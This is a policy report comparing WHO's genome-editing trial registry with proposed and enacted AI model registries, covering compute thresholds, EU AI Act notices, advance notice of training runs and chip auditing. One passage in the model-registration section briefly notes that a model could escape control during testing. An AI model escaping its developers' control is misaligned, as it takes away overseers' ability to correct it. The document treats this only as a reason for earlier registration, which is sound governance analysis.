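# The WHO Human Genome Editing Registry as a Precedent for AI Model Registries

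## How WHO set up the registry and how trials enter it

The Human Genome Editing Registry (HGE Registry) is a public online list of clinical trials that use genome editing, the deliberate alteration of DNA at chosen points in a cell. The World Health Organization (WHO) launched it in August 2019, nine months after a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. WHO finds entries by running a keyword search on records that national and regional trial registries already hold. Designers of an official AI model registry face a similar problem, because the technology moves fast, developers work in many countries, and no world body has the power to license them. WHO has been working on its registry for seven years, and had to decide early what to cover, how to enforce it and how much work to ask of developers.

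Regulators treat two kinds of genome editing very differently. Somatic editing changes the DNA of body cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Doctors have already tried it against sickle-cell disease and HIV, according to the recommendations of WHO's advisory committee, *Human Genome Editing* (2021). Germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs, sperm or their precursor cells. Laboratories can do this purely for research. When the aim is to produce a child, specialists call it heritable editing, because the child may pass the change on.

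WHO's *International Clinical Trials Registry Platform (ICTRP)* page defines a clinical trial, for registration purposes, as any study that assigns people in advance to a health-related intervention to measure its effects on their health. Registering a trial means publishing an internationally agreed set of facts about its design, conduct and administration on a public website.

### Registration and licensing

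The WHO committee's governance framework, *Human genome editing* (2021), describes a registry that lets people "track and examine" the research that scientists have entered. This is a much lighter form of oversight than the United Kingdom's licensing system, which the framework also describes. There, a statutory body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, approves the people and facilities that carry out embryo research and assisted reproduction, and keeps records of every procedure it authorises. Anyone who breaks the governing Act risks a fine or prison.

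Listing a trial in the registry does not approve it. WHO states on the access page, *Human Genome Editing (HGE) Registry*, that it does not endorse the listed trials and takes no responsibility for the accuracy or completeness of any record. Registration and approval differ most when the authority does nothing. A registry's keeper cannot stop a trial by failing to act, but a regulator can if the trial needs its permission. In the United States, a trial of heritable editing needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and such trials are effectively banned because a clause that Congress must renew every year stops the FDA from reviewing applications for them.

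### From the He affair to the launch

He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that he had used CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence, on embryos that became twin girls. He wanted to disable a gene to make the girls' cells resist HIV. He described the experiment at a summit in Hong Kong on 27–29 November. More than 500 researchers, ethicists, policymakers and others attended, according to the National Academies' proceedings, *Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2019). Scientists around the world objected that the work lacked transparency, addressed no unmet medical need and left participants poorly informed of the risks. On medical need, the committee later noted that the prospective fathers were the ones with HIV and that sperm washing would have been a reasonable alternative.

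*New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (Cohen, 2019) reports that at least half a dozen scientists knew that He Jiankui planned to implant edited embryos, or already had, and kept quiet at his request. Part of the failure was that this information stayed private, which a public register might help with. Some observers blamed a regulatory vacuum in China, while others thought existing rules clearly forbade the experiment. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court convicted He and two others under a criminal provision against practising medicine without a licence. China made heritable editing a specific offence only afterwards.

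WHO announced its expert committee on 14 December 2018. It had 18 members under two chairs, Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the FDA, and Edwin Cameron, a South African judge. WHO asked the committee to advise on governance at every level, from single institutions to the whole world, and left safety and efficacy to a separate international commission.

Before the committee met, a dispute broke out over what it should recommend. On 13 March 2019, eighteen scientists and bioethicists from seven countries published a commentary in *Nature* calling for a global moratorium on heritable editing. The signatories included the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier. Francis Collins, director of the US National Institutes of Health, endorsed the call. Governments would pledge not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country that wanted to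 proceed would have to give public notice, consult internationally, justify the particular use and establish broad support at home. The pledge would be voluntary, but Eric Lander, one of the signatories, said it could be enforced "by international opprobrium".

Opponents of a moratorium mostly agreed that nobody should make gene-edited babies yet. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore saw no need for a moratorium and had earlier called a ban "draconian". Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, argued that the laws of many countries already amounted to a global ban, and feared that a formal moratorium would cut off research funding. In WHYY's *Call for global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies*, George Daley, dean of Harvard Medical School, asked how long a moratorium should last and who would have the authority to lift it, and Jennifer Doudna, who helped develop CRISPR,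 worried about driving people into hiding. But the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaigning group, wrote in *One Week Later* that it thought a moratorium was the bare minimum and wanted a legally binding prohibition.

The committee met in Geneva on 18–19 March and agreed that it would be "irresponsible at this time" for anyone to proceed with clinical germline editing. It declined to call for a moratorium, but asked WHO to start work at once on a registry, with a broader governance framework to follow. Hamburg told reporters, "I don't think a vague moratorium is the answer" (Cohen, *WHO panel proposes new global registry for all CRISPR human experiments*). She did not rule one out, and Axios' *World Health Organization calls for strong gene editing framework* reports that it would be "part of those discussions" over the next 18 months.

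The two sides were closer than their dispute over the word "moratorium" suggests. Both thought heritable editing premature and relied on voluntary compliance, and the *Nature* editorial published beside the commentary called for "an open registry" of ethically approved laboratory studies on embryos, sperm and eggs. They differed mainly over who had to act. A moratorium depends on governments publicly binding themselves, whereas a registry requires nothing of governments and leaves the work to researchers, overseen by funders and journals. The Center for Genetics and Society objected that the committee had handed enforcement to the research community and put off the public debate.

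WHO soon moved closer in substance to those who wanted a moratorium. In June 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, announced plans to follow He's example. On 26 July WHO's *Statement on governance and oversight of human genome editing* (2019) advised regulators everywhere to refrain from approving clinical germline editing. Russia's health ministry declared in October that such work was premature and that it would not approve Rebrikov's plans. The committee counts this as proof that regulators heeded WHO's call, and the ministry did cite WHO's position with approval. But the ministry also had the power to refuse and a 2012 decree on assisted reproduction to rely on. The call for a moratorium returned in May 2025, when three professional and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy jointly asked for one lasting ten years, in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell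 Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025).

The plan for the registry changed between the committee's first and second meetings. In March, Hamburg said that studies "would be registered with WHO" (Mezher, 2019, *WHO Panel Calls for Global Gene Editing Registry*), and the committee set up a working group to decide which research to include and what facts to collect about it. By late August, the plan was to reuse the tools of WHO's existing trial platform, which already held relevant entries. WHO announced the launch on 29 August 2019. The pilot covered only clinical trials, but Medical Xpress' *WHO launches genetic research register after designer-baby scandal* (2019) described it more broadly, as a registry to track "research into human genetic manipulation".

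### The path of one trial

Nobody can register a trial with WHO, as WHO states in its questions and answers on the scheme, *Human Genome Editing Registry* (2020). A trial enters the HGE Registry because its sponsor registered it somewhere else, and the rest of the design depends on this rule.

In trials of CTX001, a treatment for the inherited blood disorder beta-thalassaemia, doctors infuse patients with their own edited blood stem cells. The sponsor of such a trial needs to file the trial's details only once, before enrolling the first patient, with either a primary registry (a national or regional trial registry that WHO recognises) or another registry that medical journals accept. WHO expects at least 20 pieces of information for each trial, according to *Establishing Standards for Gene Editing* (Hong, 2019), a commentary published at Harvard Law School.

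To gain primary status for a registry, a country first sets it up and passes rules on ethics review and trial registration. WHO's *Process for becoming a Primary registry in the ICTRP Network* then requires the country to send WHO a letter of support from the health ministry, transfer data successfully and pass an on-site audit. The registry must also accept prospective registration, meaning entries made before a trial begins, under the criteria of WHO (2009). Smaller partner registries can take part only through an affiliation, because WHO cannot receive their data directly.

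The record then goes to the International Clinical Trials Registry Platform (ICTRP), which WHO established in 2005 so the public could search the world's trials in one place. According to PAHO (2024), WHO's regional office for the Americas, the platform periodically collects a standard set of data from each contributing registry. Its network began in 2006 with three registries, one from Britain, one from the United States, and one shared by Australia and New Zealand. It had grown to 18 by the time BioMed Central published *The Registry Network*.

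At this point the CTX001 trial is one record among those of every drug, device and surgical trial on the platform. A keyword filter picks it out, using a list of terms that a working group of the committee drew up. The list includes "genome editing", "gene editing" and "CRISPR", the abbreviations "ZFN" and "TALEN" for two older families of DNA-cutting proteins, and the names of several associated products. Japan's medicines regulator, PMDA, reproduces one description of the CTX001 trial that contains the phrase "CRISPR-Cas9 Modified" stem cells, and a record with that wording matches. If the sponsor had written only "modified stem cells", the record would match only if the working group had included the product's name.

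WHO publishes every trial the search returns. It admits that the search can return trials that merely mention a keyword, and that it misses editing trials whose sponsors used other words. Researchers have since measured how many it misses. To reduce these errors, WHO regularly revises the search terms and asks users to report any gaps they notice.

A sponsor can appear in the HGE Registry without knowing that it exists. That makes the scheme cheap, and it needed no new law. But the list depends on what sponsors entered in a form they filled in for another purpose, and it misses any trial that was never registered elsewhere. In February 2020 the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy (ASGCT), the professional body for the field, suggested that WHO ask researchers in countries without registries to report their trials to it. The HGE Registry has no way to take such reports, so these researchers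 would have to find a registry abroad that accepts foreign entries.

### The planned phases

The committee planned to start with clinical trials and add laboratory research later. The first phase covers both somatic and germline trials, according to the registry's main page, WHO's *Human Genome Editing Registry*. WHO adds that including germline trials does not mean it endorses them. The second phase would add research on human embryos, and on germline cells or their precursors when scientists use the resulting eggs or sperm to create embryos, even if nobody intends a pregnancy. It would exclude work on germline cells that never leads to an embryo.

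WHO's documents differ slightly on whether the registry covers germline trials. The committee's 2021 recommendations say that the registry "is focused on" somatic trials and should include heritable ones if authorities approve any in future. In late 2019, a committee member gave much the same account in *WHO expert advisory committee on developing global standards for governance and oversight* (Lovell-Badge, 2019), describing the first phase as covering clinical applications, "currently somatic". The difference probably arises because the web page sets out what belongs in the registry, while the report describes what was in it at a time when no germline trials had been approved. But the web page refers to "any proposed" trial and the report only to approved ones, so only the web page's wording would include a rogue trial such as He Jiankui's, which had no valid approval even though he filed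 an entry for it in a Chinese trial registry.

Phase two had a more basic problem, because the registry works by filtering records from other registries, and trial registries do not collect laboratory research such as embryo studies. Someone would have to build a new registry and persuade scientists to use it, which the first phase was designed to avoid.

### What was to make researchers register

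WHO cannot fine a scientist, so the committee looked to institutions that scientists depend on. It turned first to journals because the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, had already made registration a condition of publishing a trial in 2005. This rule is a serious threat to a university researcher or a company that needs published results, but Hong points out that it does not constrain a scientist with independent money and no interest in publishing.

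Hamburg said in March 2019 that WHO would also ask funders to require registration before they paid out a grant. The committee thought funders' conditions could be very powerful, observing in its framework that one large national funder may in effect govern almost all of a country's research in the field. But it also recognized that where there is no public money, the work can move into private hands, where the government can't see it.

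The committee declared that failure to register work within the registry's scope "must be considered as a fundamental violation" of responsible stewardship of science. Slides from autumn 2019, *WHO expert advisory committee on developing global standards for governance and oversight* (Hamburg, 2019), show an intention to work with scientists, funders and publishers until the profession agreed. This norm did not fit well with what WHO built. WHO accepts no registrations itself, so a sponsor can comply only through a primary registry, where the same duty already applied to every other kind of trial. Embryo researchers had no registry to enter. Hong, writing just after the launch, found no stated consequence for a scientist who did not register.

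Companies and researchers working on somatic therapies worried about extra paperwork. *WHO's Human Genome Editing Standards Must Not Impact Somatic Cell Research*, published in the trade publication Pink Sheet (2019) within days of the committee's first meeting, reported fears that global standards for all genome editing would hurt firms whose products make no heritable changes. ASGCT's *Clinical Application of Gene Editing* (2019), a letter to the committee dated 16 August 2019, argued that national regulators already oversaw somatic trials, so a second registration would duplicate their requirements and might delay treatments. ASGCT asked WHO to limit any compulsory registry to germline cells and embryos.

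The committee kept somatic trials in the registry. According to Lovell-Badge's summary, it did so because such trials had already begun and could affect many patients, and because rogue clinics were exploiting gaps in regulation in some parts of the world. But the critics got most of what they wanted on the burden, since the pilot was not supposed to impose any on the people doing the work. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents cell and gene therapy companies, welcomed a registry less onerous than it had first expected, according to Pink Sheet's *WHO OKs New Genome Editing Registry, Calls For Governance Framework*. It is unclear from the published record whether the lobbying produced this result or the ICTRP was simply the quickest option available.

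ASGCT softened its position in its response to a WHO consultation, *Draft Governance Framework* (2020). It still saw no need to list somatic trials, but it supported pooling existing records as long as researchers in countries with their own registries had no extra steps to take. It also thought the registry might help deter controversial work. But it opposed any use of funding or publishing restrictions to enforce reporting of somatic trials in those countries, and these were the committee's only means of enforcement apart from reproach.

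## How much the registry catches and what became of its planned checks

WHO concedes that its keyword search misses some genome-editing trials. Jurić, Zlatin and Marušić (2022), in *Inadequate reporting quality of registered genome editing trials*, provide figures for estimating how many. On 12 November 2020, a little over a year after the launch, they retrieved the contents of the HGE Registry and compared them with tables of trials in two review articles from the same year. They counted trials with a registration number that used an engineered DNA-cutting protein to alter human cells for treatment or prevention, and long-term follow-ups of patients from such trials.

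The researchers found 122 records in the registry and the reviews, and kept 81. The registry held 68 of those 81 trials (84%), and the other 13 appeared only in the reviews.

The 84% coverage estimate is probably a little high, because 21 of the 81 trials are in the total only because the registry found them. A fairer estimate uses only the 60 eligible trials that the reviews listed between them. The registry had 47 of those, or 78%. Even that may be too high if the reviewers searched with the same obvious words as WHO, since both would then have missed the same obscurely worded trials.

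All 81 trials were in American, European or Chinese registries that belong to WHO's network. So WHO's platform probably already held the 13 missing records, and the search failed to pick them out. Jurić and colleagues also suggest that the platform's search tools may not be sensitive and specific enough. Their method could not find unregistered trials, since every trial in the sample needed a registration number.

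Jurić and colleagues do not give enough detail to calculate the registry's false-alarm rate, because they do not break down the 41 discarded records by reason, or by whether they came from the registry or the reviews. Some were laboratory studies, some used CRISPR only for diagnosis, and some had nothing to do with genome editing. Others were second registrations of a trial already on the list, which is a different kind of error from a false alarm. If all 41 came from the registry, 38% of its 109 records were unsuitable, but the true share could be much lower.

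A more recent study of a single national registry gives a better idea of how much irrelevant material such searches return. Li and Li (2026), in *Individualized and Platform-Designated Gene-Editing Studies in the Registered Clinical Record*, searched the US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, on 17 September 2026, using ten terms that overlap with WHO's. They found 212 records and rejected 64, mostly because they were observational studies or trials that sponsors had withdrawn before enrolling anyone. Only 29, or 14% of all the records, were rejected because they were laboratory assays or involved no editing of a patient's genome. These included records involving a CRISPR-engineered malaria parasite and gene-edited food. Li and Li screened every record twice, once with fixed rules and once with a language model, and the two screens disagreed on 27 of the 212, so it can be hard to tell whether a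 study counts even from its full record.

The 148 studies that remained are more than twice as many as Jurić and colleagues had from the same registry six years earlier. The list is built by filtering trial records, so it omits the first CRISPR treatment designed for a single patient, an infant with a severe metabolic disease, in February 2025. Doctors gave the treatment as clinical care, under a US procedure that allows individual patients to receive unapproved drugs, and Li and Li note that this route creates no registry record. Inconsistent wording in the records is also a problem. Li and Li found one cell therapy registered twice, once as base-edited (base editing is a newer form of CRISPR that changes single DNA letters) and once only as "genetically modified".

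### What the records contain

The entries for the 81 trials in the 2020 sample had large gaps, and finding a trial is of limited use if its entry contains little information.

| Feature of the record | Trials (of 81) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor registered before enrolling the first participant | 55 | 68% |
| Ethics approval number or date given | 13 | 16% |
| Editing tool not named | 33 | 41% |
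| Method of delivering the tool into cells not stated | 65 | 80% |
| Results posted in a registry | 3 | 4% |
| Results published in a journal | 12 | 15% |

The figure for early registration looks better when compared with medicine as a whole. Jurić and colleagues cite a 2018 study of about 10,500 randomised trials in all fields, which found that only 42% had registered in advance. Results were scarce at least partly because most of the trials were still running. About half were also in the earliest phase of testing, which US rules on reporting results do not cover.

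Other gaps are harder to excuse. By May 2021, 33 trials had passed their stated completion dates, yet the registries still listed seven of them as recruiting and three as not yet recruiting. Only one trial, an early test of CRISPR-edited immune cells in people with advanced lung cancer, had results in both a registry and a journal. The registry's field for deaths from any cause recorded none, but the journal article reported that 11 of the 12 participants had died of their cancer within two years. No one suggests the editing caused these deaths, but anyone who relied on the registry would have been misled about what happened to the patients.

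There is little sign of improvement since. Li and Li found posted results for five of the 23 studies that had finished more than a year before their search, though they caution that the group is too small to support a firm conclusion. They also found a case where registration worked as intended, making public an outcome that no journal would have had to print. A Chinese trial of a gene editor for a rare developmental disorder enrolled one person and, according to its record, ended because that person died.

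Five records in six gave neither a number nor a date for the ethics approval, which is the most damaging figure in the table for someone trying to judge whether a trial is safe or properly approved. Those trials may have had approval, but a reader could not check.

### What He Jiankui's entry exposed

One of the 81 trials was He Jiankui's, the only one in the sample that involved editing embryos. His entry in the Chinese Clinical Trial Registry (ChiCTR1800019378) predates the HGE Registry by nine months, so it is evidence about trial registration in general. It is still the best evidence available, because it shows what effect registration had when someone was making gene-edited babies.

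He Jiankui registered his trial very late, on 8 November 2018. Chinese investigators found that he had recruited couples from March 2017, 20 months earlier, according to *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021). Associated Press' *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (2019) reports that in April 2018, about seven months before registering, he emailed the Nobel laureate Craig Mello about a pregnancy under the subject line "Success!" Mello objected and asked not to be kept informed. MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) dates the twins' birth to October, which would put the registration after their birth. He Jiankui himself said they were born in early November, according to Caixin's *Researcher Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment* (2018).

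He Jiankui registered his trial because he wanted to publish in *Nature*, which requires authors to register a clinical trial before they submit a paper about it. His team submitted the manuscript around 19 November. By then Antonio Regalado, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, had a lead, and on 25 November he broke the story from the registry documents. According to his article, reprinted in The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2019), the documents described a plan to edit embryos and transfer them to women's wombs. They included data from genetic tests on fetuses as late as 24 weeks, and indicated that one fetus was a mosaic, a mixture of cells edited in different ways. They did not reveal that the twins had been born. He Jiankui announced the births himself, in a series of online videos, almost as soon as the article appeared.

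He Jiankui's experiment would probably have become public even without the registry entry, because he was due to speak at the Hong Kong summit that week and had already given his manuscripts to the Associated Press. The entry made it public before he was ready. He had expected to announce it with a paper under review at a leading journal.

The registry's staff had doubts about the trial from the start. They told He on 8 November that it did not meet their requirements, Caixin found, and by 28 November he had not answered their questions about ethics review, consent, design and funding. *China Gene-Editing Scientist's Project Rejected For WHO Database* (Wei 2018) reports that they then rejected the application, saying he could not supply data on individual participants. But the entry was online the whole time. If the registry had kept it private until the staff were satisfied, Regalado would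 not have found it.

The journals' rule made He, a secretive scientist, describe his experiment in public, but too late. It affected him only when he wanted to publish, and by then the embryos had become children. The Chinese registry itself required researchers to register before recruiting anyone, but Caixin could not establish the penalty for breaking this rule.

### False legitimacy

A public list can also help the people it is supposed to expose. In stem cell medicine, clinics have registered procedures as trials to look respectable. WHO's 2021 recommendations describe how a clinic enters a treatment with little or no scientific basis in a trial registry, often with no sign that it will ever run a trial. Desperate patients then find the entry on an official website and take it for a sign of approval. Some registries make this easy because they do not require ethics approval.

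The HGE Registry is open to the same abuse, perhaps more than the registries it draws on, because it puts unvetted records under WHO's name. WHO's disclaimer will not help patients who don't read it, and most records in the 2020 sample gave no ethics details that a careful patient could check. WHO's governance framework also includes a scenario about unscrupulous clinics that expand from assisted reproduction into heritable editing.

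Excluding dubious trials from a registry protects patients from being misled, but it also hides those trials from reporters, regulators and other scientists. He Jiankui's trial was as dubious as any registered, and the public benefited from seeing it. A registry can keep such trials visible by publishing them with a clear warning, but somebody then has to read the records and decide which ones deserve a warning.

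### The five recommendations of 2021

In July 2021 the WHO committee made five recommendations about registries. Four were meant to bring human supervision to a list that was compiled automatically.

The first proposed check was for WHO to confirm that an ethics committee had approved each somatic trial before the trial entered the HGE Registry. National registries would have had to collect details of the approval in a form that is easy to translate. This would have been a drastic change, because only 13 of the 81 records in the 2020 figures contained any such details. A rule that required only a document would also have missed fraud like He Jiankui's. He Jiankui posted an ethics approval with his registry entry, and Chinese investigators later found that he had forged the review papers. Checking with the hospital named in the entry might have caught him, since the hospital denied any involvement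 once the story broke.

The second request was for national and regional registries to tag relevant trials with a common keyword, such as "human genome editing". This would take the least work of the five and would let the search find the 13 trials it missed, provided sponsors used the tag. In September 2026 Li and Li still had to search the US registry with ten separate terms and read through the results, which suggests that no reliable common tag was in use there.

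The committee also proposed a way to flag trials of concern. WHO would draw up criteria, perhaps by adapting its existing standards for trial registries, and would say publicly when a trial failed to meet them. This is hard to reconcile with the first recommendation, which would keep unapproved trials out of the registry, unless WHO leaves such trials off the main list but still publishes a warning about them. The committee's wording seems to suggest this arrangement.

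A small standing committee of experts was to monitor the registry, update the search terms and definitions, set standards for editing trials and flag any that looked worrying, much as peer reviewers do for a journal. The committee warned that its members' conflicts of interest would need careful handling.

The last recommendation was that WHO support scientists in developing a separate registry for basic and preclinical research, covering the same embryo and germline studies as the planned second phase of the HGE Registry. The committee hoped that the new registry would also keep researchers from duplicating each other's work. The recommendation was a retreat from the 2019 plan, in which WHO would extend its own registry. Now the scientific community would build the registry, with help from funders and journals, and another organisation might have to host it.

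WHO's main page for the registry, as of June 2026, gives no sign that any of this happened. It still describes the first phase as a pilot and says a second phase "will also cover" embryo research. It does not mention ethics checks, flags or a standing committee. But the page is weak evidence, because it has plainly gone years without a proper revision. It still says that the original committee, which finished its work in 2021, "will engage" with interested groups about how the registry should operate. WHO may have acted on some of the recommendations without updating the page. The page does show that, almost seven years after the launch, WHO had not declared the pilot over in the place a visitor would look first.

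The recommendations called for WHO's Science Division to begin reviewing progress within three years (by July 2024) and to finish within another 18 months (by January 2026 at the latest). The registry's page does not mention the review or its findings.

A lack of money may explain some of the delay. Unlike a keyword search, ethics checks and expert monitoring need people to read records and follow up on them, year after year. The committee stressed that WHO should avoid unfunded mandates, and it expected attention and resources to be scarce during the COVID-19 pandemic. But it did not attach a budget to the registry proposals.

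The committee separately asked WHO to lead the creation of a confidential channel for reporting illegal, unregistered or unsafe editing work. This might have done more about He than any of these five, because Mello and the others who knew of his plans had no obvious place to take their concerns.

### Embryo-editing companies

Companies working on embryo editing in 2025 and 2026 are the kind of developer the public most wanted to hear about after 2018. Whether the HGE Registry covers them depends on how far their work has progressed.

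The registry does not cover a company that only edits embryos in the laboratory until WHO starts the second phase, and even then it would not cover the company's animal experiments. A company could therefore raise money, develop its methods and announce that it intends to make gene-edited children without doing anything the registry now covers.

Once the company transfers an edited embryo to a woman's womb as part of a trial, the trial falls within the registry's first phase as WHO's page words it, even without a regulator's approval. But the trial would appear in the registry only if the company registered it somewhere. He Jiankui registered his trial because he wanted to publish a journal paper, and a company with private investors and paying customers may not want to publish one.

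A fertility clinic could also avoid running a trial at all by selling embryo editing as a service, without studying the effects, in a country that does not forbid it. The committee wanted WHO to declare that editing research should take place only in countries with rules and oversight for it. But a clinic that sold the procedure as treatment would have no trial to register, so the HGE Registry would not include its patients' children, just as it does not include the infant treated in 2025.

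## Laws and proposals for registering AI, and how far they cite the WHO registry

Only a clinical trial creates an entry in the HGE Registry. For AI, lawmakers and researchers have chosen three different triggers for registration. Some want developers to register each trained model. Some want notice before the start of a training run, the computation that produces a model. Others register a deployment, meaning a service that people can use.

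Models, training runs and deployments don't match up one to one. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI published GPT-3 as a family of eight models, only some of which reached the public, and that by 2024 the name covered at least fifty. A register of deployments would omit the models OpenAI never released, while a register of training runs would include runs that produced nothing anyone used.

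### Compute thresholds

Most schemes need a cut-off so that small projects, such as students' models, don't have to be registered. Ideally, the cut-off would depend on what a model can do, but Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments often learn this only after the developer has trained or even released the model. Regulators therefore use training computation as a stand-in. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The figure is the total for the whole of training, not the speed of the machine.

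A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a model by multiplying its number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 16 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 4 × 10^25 operations. That is above the threshold of 10^25 in Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act but below the 10^26 that President Biden chose in a 2023 executive order. McKernon and colleagues give the European threshold as around 10^26, which doesn't match Article 51.

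Any fixed threshold goes out of date. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations in September 2024 would take about 10^25 by early 2027, and its developer would not have to file. Developers are also using far more computation. GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 operations and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, and Belfield thinks a run of 2 × 10^29 is possible by 2030. Regulators therefore have a reason to lower the threshold, to keep covering models of the same ability, and a reason to raise it, to keep the list short. Belfield expects it to rise, so that it affects only a few systems at the frontier.

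### Registering models

McKernon and colleagues propose that each national government keep a register of frontier models, the most capable of their day. The developer would file before giving the public access to a model. A model would qualify if it passed any one of four tests:

- at least 10^26 operations of training;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data;
- at least 10^12 parameters active while it runs;
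- at least 10^23 operations, if the training data came mainly from a high-risk field such as biological weapons or cyberattack, or if the model had proved able to make such work easier.

These numbers are an example chosen to exclude every model released before 2024. The first three would also have excluded Llama 3.1, which came out that year.

Under McKernon and colleagues' proposal, developers would report a model's size and training compute to within 10%, and the amount of training data to within 5%. They would also describe the model's general design, how they protect it from theft, the tests they ran and the results, and how they monitor it for problems after release. They would not have to disclose where the data came from, whether it was under copyright, or where their data centres are. McKernon and colleagues leave out data centre locations partly because the addresses would help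 saboteurs. They also acknowledge that companies would fight such questions and might delay the whole register.

To reduce paperwork, a developer could group similar models into a family. It would file in full only for a version that exceeded the family's previous maximum by about 20% in size, compute, data or some dangerous ability. Other versions would need only a name. The developer would confirm or correct its entries twice a year. Every model in a family would have to meet the rules that apply to the most capable one, to discourage companies from putting all their models into one family.

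The timing of registration is a compromise. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, if it escapes control during testing or somebody steals it. They note that drug developers must register with the FDA before clinical trials begin. But early in development a company can't report final compute or test results, and many models are never released. They want governments to require earlier registration eventually, once officials have the staff for it.

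Only approved officials could read the entries. The public could look up whether a developer had registered a particular model, but nothing more. The proposal gives the usual reasons for this, trade secrets and the risk that criminals could learn from test results how to misuse a model. It also gives a political reason, that a closed register would be quicker to set up and would meet less resistance from the companies.

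McKernon and colleagues rely mainly on customers for enforcement. A business that used or resold a qualifying model would have to check that the developer had registered it, or risk a fine. Banks already have to check their customers' identities, and American pharmacies have to check that prescribers are licensed. Fines on developers, set as a share of annual turnover or charged daily, would be a secondary measure.

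Making customers check registration is a clever way to enforce the rule with few inspectors, because a developer would lose sales as soon as large customers refused an unregistered model. But customers would have to check only models above the thresholds, and they could not see the figures that decide this, which would be in the confidential part of the register. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to promise in their contracts that a model is either registered or exempt, so customers would often take the developer's word for it. A company that kept a powerful model for its own use would have no customers to check its registration and no duty to file.

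The proposal rules out licences and mandatory safety standards, and denies that the register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. But it also says the register could help governments enforce licences, compulsory off switches and limits on who may use the most powerful models, so a wary company might not be reassured.

The European Union already has a similar requirement. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will, so the duty can begin before training ends. The provider must include information showing that the model meets the threshold, and may argue that the model still poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

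The European notice has more direct consequences than an entry in McKernon and colleagues' register. Once a model counts as posing systemic risk, its provider must test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of these models, while protecting trade secrets. The duty to notify has applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

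### Advance notice of training runs

Belfield proposes that companies tell their government about a planned frontier run before it begins. At first they would only have to give notice. Later the regulator might ask for a risk assessment, perhaps as a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear power plant operators submit. Eventually companies might need the regulator's approval before starting a run. That would amount to licensing, which McKernon and colleagues specifically want to keep separate from their register.

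Belfield wants early notice because a finished model may already be dangerous, and a thief may already have copied it. But a company giving early notice can only forecast what the model will be able to do. Belfield disagrees with McKernon's group about whether it is worse to get reliable information too late or a forecast in time to act on it.

Belfield also proposes a way to find companies that do not file. Operators of the largest data centres would report how their chips are being used, and auditors could send coded challenges to chips picked at random. A chip that failed to answer in time might be running an undeclared job. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, not what it was computing. Regulators could halt a run that broke the rules and punish those responsible. They could also stop a company that refused oversight from accumulating the advanced chips it would need.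 The notices would go to the government and would not be listed publicly.

All this assumes that frontier training will keep needing huge concentrations of scarce hardware. Belfield estimates that regulators would have to watch only five to ten companies, and that many steps in the chip supply chain have at most three suppliers worldwide. Belfield concedes that the scheme would be much less appealing if developers found much more efficient methods or learned to spread training over many sites.

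Under an order from President Biden, the United States briefly required developers of the largest AI models to report ongoing and planned training, how they were protecting the resulting models, and what they had found when they tried to make a model misbehave. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would include plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

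### Registering deployments

China's algorithm registry, announced in 2021, covers services. According to McKernon and colleagues, the provider of a service with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" must report its name, the field in which it will use the algorithm and an assessment of its own system within ten days of publication. The registry's main purpose is to control AI's effect on public opinion.

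Chatbots and other generative services face a stricter filing requirement under measures that took effect in August 2023. The provider submits a security assessment to the Cyberspace Administration of China through the agency's local office and in practice waits for acceptance before opening the service to the public, so the filing works much like a permit. The administration publishes the names of accepted services and their providers, but not the assessments. It had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year.

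Since April 2024, apps built on a filed model have had to display the model's name and filing number, much like the badge McKernon and colleagues suggest for registered models. The 2022 rules on algorithms cap fines for failing to file at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), so a large company has more to fear from an order to suspend the service.

Western governments have also registered deployments, but more narrowly. New York City began listing its own agencies' algorithmic tools under a 2019 mayoral order. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, such as those in policing and education, separate from the notices about large models. McKernon and colleagues regard the database as mainly a contact directory.

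### The American framework of 2026

The current American arrangement gives officials access to the model itself. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" in which companies let the government examine their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. Companies may not feel free to decline the voluntary review after seeing a competitor lose its best products for weeks.

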